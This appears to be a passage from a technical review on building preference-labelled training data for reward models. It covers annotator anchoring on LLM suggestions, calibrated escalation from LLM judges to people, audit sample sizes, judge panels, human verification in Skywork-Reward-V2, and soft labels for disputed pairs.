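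The students' behaviour over all the tweets is better evidence. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't come to trust it more over time. If the model was right on about 68% of new tweets, the students made roughly as many corrections as a careful checker would, but the new tweets have no expert labels, so nobody knows whether they corrected the right ones. The students worked at home, and the study has no reliable figures for speed. Beck and colleagues threw out the labels of one student who spent less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion.

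The difference between the studies may be due to how plausible the wrong suggestions were. The model labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government measures, an error most readers would spot. GPT-4's mistakes about overlapping themes in a conversation are harder to recognise, and it is often unclear whether they are mistakes at all.

All three studies concern labels for a single text, and an LLM's label could sway people more or less when they choose between two responses. If its influence depends on how plausible the label seems, it should be weak when one response is plainly bad and strong when both are good. That would be unfortunate, because the panel's own label is also least reliable on close pairs. Even so, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people and LLMs together produced more accurate labels than people alone.

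A builder could measure anchoring directly on preference pairs by showing the panel's label on a random subset of pairs and the opposite label on the rest. If people pick response A 80% of the time when A is the proposed label and 50% of the time when B is, the proposed label changes the answer on at least 30% of pairs. With 200 answers in each condition, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine percentage points, small enough to detect an effect as large as the crowdworkers showed.

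### Designs that protect the first judgment

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, cite both anchoring studies from 2024 and 2025 as a reason to let people label first. Their dataset, made at the language-learning company Duolingo, records what short sentences in eleven languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent. The process for each sentence has three steps:

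1. A model labels the sentence, and the builders use its answer only to choose what people should relabel. They pick about twice as many sentences on which the model disagrees with the old label as sentences on which it agrees.
2. One trained annotator per language labels the chosen sentences without seeing the model's answers.
3. A senior expert audits random items and reviews selected cases where model and annotator disagree. If the evidence is unclear, the annotator's label stands.

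The last rule favors the human label when there is doubt, which should partly offset the influence of the model's answer on an expert who knows it. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they had no comparison group that saw the model's answers from the start.

Their results do show a drawback of working without a model. Judged against the final labels, the labels that annotators originally assigned were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but annotators often missed about half of the cases, with recall around 0.5. True recall is probably higher, because the sample favours disputed sentences and the guidelines had changed in the meantime. Still, comparing blind labels with a model's afterwards can catch oversights without letting the model influence the first answer.

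Hiding the panel's label from human checkers suits preference pairs because checkers have to read both responses anyway. The only extra step is comparing their choice with the panel's afterwards. If checkers work much faster when they can see the label, they may be reading less, and dataset builders should look at what they skip before counting the time as saved.

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well small models inspect photographs of factory products. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers and screened them for faults. Twelve people with graduate-level expertise then reviewed every item, including those GPT-5 had not flagged. The review took about 560 hours, or nearly three minutes for each of the 11,890 questions in the final set. Checking the unflagged items was sensible, because a model that writes a wrong answer may well fail to flag it when screening.

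GPT-5 also scored the tested models' answers. Arunan and colleagues had five people from outside the original twelve evaluate a random 5% of the open-ended questions, and they agreed with GPT-5 93.8% of the time. Using new people was meant to reduce anchoring. It prevents reviewers from defending their own earlier edits, but their agreement is independent evidence only if they also decided before seeing GPT-5's score.

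### Sending uncertain items to people

Having humans review every item is expensive, so many builders want LLM judges to decide the easy items and pass the rest to humans. It is hard to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a known limit. Trust or Escalate, a method by Jung and colleagues, chooses such a threshold for comparisons between two responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and extends it to longer lists of responses.

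Both methods need a calibration set, which is a sample of items with human labels. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the judge's confidence comes from five simulated annotators: the same model answers five times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt, and the program averages the probabilities. To set the threshold, the program starts at a very high confidence and works down. At each level it counts the calibration items that qualify and the judge's errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate:

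upper bound = the largest rate r at which seeing so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.

Here δ is the risk the builder accepts that the guarantee fails, for example 10%. The program stops when the bound exceeds the permitted error rate. Suppose that rate is also 10% and 300 items qualify. If the judge is wrong on 20 of them (6.7%), the bound is about 9% and the threshold passes. With 24 errors (8%), the bound is about 10.4% and the threshold fails. At least 22 items must qualify for any threshold to pass, even if the judge gets all of them right.

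Items below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and those that no judge can settle go to people.

This works only if higher confidence means fewer errors, and that relationship weakens as the list of responses grows. The judge has to spread its probability over more options, and a low probability for the top response may just mean that several responses are good. Li and colleagues compared pairs of confidence levels and counted how often the judge agreed with people less at the higher level. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five responses and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless for predicting agreement.

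Their remedy is to shorten the list first:

1. For each calibration item, the program records where the judge ranked the response that people preferred. It then finds the rank k that covers 90% of items. With 99 items, this is the 90th smallest rank. If that is 3, the shortlist for every new item is the judge's top three.
2. Within the shortlist, the program measures the judge's lead, which is the gap between its first choice and the next best. It accepts the first choice if the lead clears a calibrated threshold and otherwise passes the item on.

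If each step allows a 10% error rate, the accepted choices should match the human preference at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and ten responses per item, the method met this target in 95% to 97% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The original one-step rule, which Jung and colleagues designed for pairs, met it in 61% to 70%.

The table gives the published results for GPT-OSS-120B. The last column multiplies the two before it.

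| Dataset | Agreement with people on all items | Share of items decided | Agreement on decided items | Right decisions as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 58% | 70% | 89% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54% | 64% | 88% | 56% |
| HH-RLHF | 60% | 72% | 90% | 65% |
| AlpacaEval | 57% | 69% | 89% | 61% |

These results suggest that between 28% and 36% of items would go to people, but the figures are inconsistent. If the judge is right on 58% of all TL;DR items, it can't be right on 62% of them after declining to decide some. Even if it declined only items it would have got wrong, it could decide at most 65% of items at 89% agreement. The same problem appears on all four datasets and for the two other judges in the paper's main comparison. The second step might explain the discrepancy if it chooses a different response from the judge's original choice, but the paper defines the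 accepted response as the judge's own prediction. Until someone resolves this, a builder should expect to send more than a third of items to people.

Chaining several judges leaves fewer items undecided. On TL;DR, a chain of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B decided 81% of items. Li and colleagues write that the strongest model in such a chain runs on fewer than 30% of items, but that figure is its share of the decisions. It also runs on the 19% of items that it leaves undecided, so it runs on about 42% of all items.

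The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the calibration set, so a threshold set on chat questions may not hold for code. It also holds only on average, so the permitted errors could all fall on one topic. Finally, it covers agreement with the calibration labels, so a confident judge would pass the test too easily if the people who made those labels had seen its answers first.

### What checking only disagreements leaves behind

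A panel offers a simpler measure of confidence, which is the split of its votes. Many builders accept unanimous labels and send only the disputed items to people. Kohli's nine-judge panel, described in the previous section, shows how much this can achieve. On the 1,000 MNLI items:

| | Items | Wrong majority labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | 251 | 36.9% |
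| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 28.0% |

If people relabel all 681 disputed items perfectly, the error rate falls from 28.0% to 2.9%, leaving 29 errors. The disputed items are the right place to start because they contain one error for every 2.7 checks, compared with one in 11 among the unanimous items. Better checkers can't lower the error rate below 2.9%, because the remaining errors are in the unanimous items, which they never see.

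Real checkers leave more errors than perfect checkers would. If they are right on 90% of the disputed items, they get 68 wrong, which brings the total to 97 errors, or 9.7%.

Having the same people relabel the unanimous items as well would help only if they are more accurate than the unanimous panel, or if a second person settles each conflict. A checker with 90% accuracy would get about 32 of the 319 items wrong, slightly more than the panel's 29.

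The threshold method from the previous subsection would be stricter. With 29 errors in 319 items, the upper bound on the error rate of unanimous verdicts is about 11.5%, so a builder who allows an error rate of at most 10% would have to send every item to people, including the unanimous ones.

MNLI is a hard case, but the floor could be even higher for preference pairs. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, even if people perfectly relabelled every pair on which the panel split, the panel's unanimous verdicts would still contradict the human label on 12% to 21% of all pairs.

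### What a random audit can prove

The only way to learn about errors on which all the judges agree is to check some items whatever the judges said. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A builder who checks 50 labels and finds none wrong can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of all the labels are wrong. For larger samples, this limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of labels checked. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 checks with no errors. Lambert prices one human preference at a dollar or more, so these checks would cost about $300 or more.

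Where the builder draws the audit sample matters as much as its size. Suppose people have perfectly relabelled Kohli's disputed items, leaving 29 errors among the 1,000 items, all in the 319 unanimous ones. A random audit of 50 items from the full set would have a more than 20% chance of missing every error. Drawing all 50 from the unanimous items lowers that chance to below 1%, and the audit should find four or five errors.

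A small audit that finds errors gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Five errors in a sample of 50 is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. RobustMAD used a larger sample, 5% of its open-ended questions, which is 369 if each question counts once. At that size, the margin of error on its 93.8% agreement is about 2.5 points.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every wrong label. If anchoring leads auditors to accept half of the wrong labels they see, 50 clean checks only show that the error rate is below about 12%. Auditors should therefore label the sample blind, and a second person should settle any conflicts.

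## What training on aggregated preferences shows

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, but builders mostly care about the model they will train on them. More accurate labels may improve that model only a little, because random mistakes partly cancel out across many training pairs. The best-controlled test is to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts and vary only how the labels are merged or checked.

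### Training only on rankings that repeat

In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) ran an early test of this kind with GPT-4 as the only judge. Seven models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers randomly reshuffled each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last all five times.

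Devine measured consistency with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For m rankings of n responses,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Each response's ranks are added to give a total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For five rankings of seven responses, W = S/700. If all five rankings are identical, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35, and W is 1. If every response has the same total, W is 0.

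For each prompt, Devine used the answer with the highest Borda count as the positive example and the one with the lowest as the negative. He then trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on all the prompts, and separately on the 75%, 50% and 25% with the highest W. ORPO, the training method, uses these pairs without a reward model.

| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
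| None (the starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |
| Random half | about 1,357 | 7.47 | not reported |

MT-Bench is a set of chat questions, used here in six languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions. The random half is the most useful comparison because it has as many prompts as the consistent half, which isolates the effect of which prompts were chosen. On MT-Bench, the model trained on the consistent half scored 0.44 points higher than the one trained on the random half and 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the full set.

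The evidence is still limited. GPT-4 supplied the labels and a later version of it scored MT-Bench, so the gain may partly reflect GPT-4's biases. Belebele has fixed answers, but its results are erratic. Training on the most consistent half of the data lowered the chatbot's score by six points, while training on the top 75% or the top 25% barely lowered it. Label quality can't easily explain that pattern. If single training runs vary this much, a gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench could also be due to chance.

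W is also an odd way to filter training pairs, because it depends on the ranks of all seven answers while training uses only the top and bottom ones. If all five rankings agree on the best and worst answers but the other five answers rotate through the middle places, W is only 0.64, even though the training pair is undisputed. Devine suggests comparing only the best and worst answers instead.

### A panel against a single judge

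A judge can repeat the same mistake five times, so Devine proposed using several models as a next step. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, considered a jury for building preference data and decided against it. They tested all 57 possible juries of two to six members, drawn from two Gemma, two Llama and two GPT-4o models, on three sets of human preferences. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels:

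| | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best single judge | 0.389 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best jury | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |

Picking the best of 57 juries after seeing the results leaves more room for luck than picking the best of six single judges. On FairEval, the jury's lead amounts to about two answers out of 80. The best jury on MT-Bench, GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.273 on FairEval, less than GPT-4o alone.

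Arif and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o alone label their dataset. For each prompt, it picked the best of three drafts as the accepted response and rejected the other two. The researchers left training a model on this data to future work.

*EvoLM* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trains a chatbot together with the rubrics that LLM judges use to grade responses, and compares rewards from a single judge with rewards merged from five judges in several ways. The single judge produced the best chatbot, with an average score of 69.3%, against 66.2% to 67.7% for the merged rewards. The paper attributes this to the judges using their scales differently, which blurred the differences between good and bad responses. All five judges had only one to four billion parameters, so a panel of strong models might do better. The single judge also seems to have been the model that later tested the rubrics,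 which would have given it an advantage on that part of the comparison.

A panel did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which trained a model on its own solutions to maths problems. Keeping the solutions whose final answers matched a consensus of other models raised its MATH-500 score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for keeping those that matched its own most common answer and 5.5 for using the correct answers. On two other tests, the consensus version lost 0.7 and 1.3 points. The researchers ran each version only once. Maths answers are also easier to vote on than preferences, because models that make different mistakes seldom arrive at the same wrong number.

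*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained reward models on labels merged from 52 small judging programs written by GPT-4o, and compared them with reward models trained on one LLM's labels. The programs' labels gave better results on a set of harder chat comparisons, by 2.2 points on one dataset and 8.7 on another, but worse results on ordinary chat and reasoning. They cost about five cents in total. The merging step used Snorkel, which estimates how reliable each source of labels is, and was 5.2% more accurate than a majority vote of the same programs. The comparison with one LLM's labels doesn't isolate the effect of adding votes, because programs also make different mistakes from LLM judges.

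Neither these experiments nor Hu and colleagues' test of PGED compares a reward model trained on a single LLM judge's labels with one trained on a panel's majority labels for the same preference pairs. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a panel's labels train a better model than its best member's labels do.

### Human verification in Skywork-Reward-V2

The evidence for human checking is stronger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* starts from 40 million preference pairs in more than 40 public sources, many with labels of doubtful quality. The builders worked through them as follows:

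1. Annotators label a gold set. They see each pair with LLM-written notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what the user would want and how to judge the responses. They must use a search engine to check facts and an LLM to run code. They may consult LLMs, but the final decision is theirs.
2. The builders train a reward model on "silver" pairs, which LLMs have labelled, and test it on the gold set. For each gold pair that it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar unverified pairs. For each one it gets right with confidence p, they retrieve up to 8(1 − p), rounded up.
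3. A panel of LLMs labels the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answers several times, and the program merges the answers within each model and then across models. The new labels join the silver set, and the cycle runs eight times.
4. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, helps to filter the remaining millions. A pair stays if its original label agrees with this model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from step 2.

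The final training set has 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. The builders put the cost at 10 to 70 cents per label, although some annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

To see what the people contributed, the builders repeated steps 1 to 3 without them. These are the average benchmark scores of the reward models after eight rounds, on an early version of the data:

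| Labels used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLM judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 83.0 |

Human guidance was worth 4.8 points when the builders only filtered the data, and 8.5 when they also reversed the rejected labels.

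Most of the improvement came from combining human and LLM work, as people without tools and LLMs without human examples each achieved little. In a one-round test that started from a reward model at 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding the LLM-written notes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and LLM tools raised it to 74.2. The gain to 71.4 is too small to trust, because the three batches of data in this test could differ by up to 0.6 points by themselves. In another one-round test, filtering with a plain LLM vote added 0.1 points, and giving the LLMs similar gold examples added 0.9 over plain LLM annotation.

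The combination also agreed most often with the gold labels. LLMs with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% of the objective pairs, compared with 81% for people without LLM tools and 75% for LLMs alone. This comparison is partly circular because people with LLM tools made the gold labels, and for many objective pairs an LLM had marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator looked. People without those tools would naturally match such labels less often. The training results are better evidence because their test labels come from other datasets.

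The weak result for LLMs alone may also be out of date, because the one-round tests were run early in the project with a weaker panel. When the builders later combined the verdicts of all the LLMs they had used, including newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the panel averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for their eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The builders say they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale labelling. Repeating the test with current models would show how much humans still contribute.

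Better reward models led to better chatbots. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat tests after training with the new reward model. With an older reward model that seems to have the same underlying model and size, it averaged 31.6, below the 33.2 it scored before this stage of training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.3 with the new reward model, 45.9 with the older one and 40.0 before this stage. LLM judges also score these tests, so part of the gain could come from preferences that the judges share with the LLMs that labelled the data.

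### Keeping the split instead of the winner

The alternative to a majority label is a soft label, which records the share of votes, so a 3–1 split becomes a target of 0.75 instead of 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as the average of several yes-or-no votes.

Let P be the reward model's predicted probability that A beats B, and q the target. The usual training loss is

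loss = −q × ln(P) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − P).

With a majority label, q is 1 and the second term disappears. The table shows how the two targets treat the same predictions:

| A's lead in score | P | Loss with target 1 | Loss with target 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When the target is 1, a bigger lead always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A target of 0.75 instead gives the lowest loss at a lead of 1.1, and the loss rises if the lead grows further. Training on the four votes as separate examples has the same effect, since three favour A and one favours B. A builder can therefore use soft labels without new software by leaving the votes unmerged.

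Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that even a reward model trained on soft labels loses something. If 75% of people prefer A, a chatbot trained to maximise a single reward will tend to produce A every time, and the other 25% never get the answer they prefer. They propose training several reward models, each with a weight, so that the weighted share preferring A matches the share of people who do. The calibration error is the average of

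(share of reward models that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)².

A single reward model that picks A has an error of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 on this pair. Four equally weighted models, three of which pick A, together have an error of zero.

Finding a perfect set of reward models is NP-hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If each model could copy the preferences of one randomly chosen person, k models would have an expected error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would bring it to 0.01 or less. In practice, they train the models one at a time, fitting each to the error that the earlier ones leave.

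Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several votes per pair. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single yes-or-no model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six. That bar is lower than it sounds, because a single Bradley-Terry model that predicted 75% for the pair above would also have an error of zero if its probabilities counted. They count only which answer a model scores higher because they care about the resulting chatbot, but they didn't train any chatbots. Instead, they had each reward model rank 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. The paper is a good argument for keeping people's votes, but it doesn't show that soft labels train a better single reward model than majority labels do.

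### Whether a split among models means anything

The argument for soft labels assumes that the votes come from the people whose preferences matter. LLM judges may split for reasons other than a difference in values. In Devine's experiment, GPT-4 disagreed with itself when only the order of the answers and of its explanations changed. Kohli's nine judges sometimes unanimously chose an answer that most people had not chosen, and a soft label would then have been 1, which means full confidence in that answer. One of Halpern and colleagues' own four datasets also fails to meet the assumption, because its ten votes per pair come from reward models.

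A 3–1 split doesn't justify a target of 0.75 even when it comes purely from mistakes. If four independent judges are each right 70% of the time and vote 3–1 for A, the probability that A is the better response is 84%. Correlated errors lower that probability. The right target depends on how the judges err, which can't be determined from the split alone.

A builder can instead set the training target by measuring how often people agree with the panel's majority. Suppose people label 300 of the pairs on which the panel split 3–1, without seeing the votes, and agree with the majority on 62% of them. The target for such pairs should then be about 0.62, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. The same check on unanimous pairs might give 0.85 instead of 1. These targets still reflect that some labels are safer than others, but they don't treat the vote share of four LLMs as an estimate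 of human opinion.

### What discarding disputed pairs loses

Most builders use the simpler method of dropping the disputed pairs. A rough calculation shows why this often works. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 700 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on 10% of those, and its majority is wrong on 35% of the other 300. If errors are random and correct labels on any of the pairs would teach the model the same thing, the 700 unanimous labels are worth about as much as 448 perfect ones. Using all 1,000 labels with equal weight lowers that to about 423, because the disputed labels add more noise than information. Giving the disputed pairs less weight raises the total to 475, so they can add a little information.

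Pairs kept by a filter for agreement can differ from the ones it drops, so they may not teach a model the same things. The most consistent quarter of Devine's data has no prompts in 13 of the 62 languages, and it includes 39 of the 86 Vietnamese prompts but only 16 of the 97 English ones. The gap between Vietnamese and English probably arose because all seven models wrote good English answers, which were hard for GPT-4 to rank consistently, while some of their Vietnamese answers were plainly bad. A filter for agreement therefore favours pairs with large differences in quality, and a reward model trained on them gets few examples of how to choose between two good answers.

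Some of the rejected pairs are also clear cases with the wrong label. The Skywork builders reversed labels from the 14 million pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, which raised their best reward model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the reversals, although the builders say that nobody has checked this pool rigorously. Reversal needs an accurate filter. When the builders used two older reward models as the filter, people agreed with only 60% of the reversals, which is little better than chance.

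The case for dropping pairs is better when even people can't decide between the responses. The Skywork annotators discarded such pairs and gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones. In early experiments that the builders describe as under-studied, reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. But the builders admit that their approach may miss minority preferences, and they noticed that the pairs in several benchmarks have a clearly better response. A reward model could score well on these benchmarks without having learned anything about contested questions. To find out what is lost by dropping disputed pairs, a builder could ask many people to label a few hundred of them, then compare reward models trained with and without the disputed pairs.
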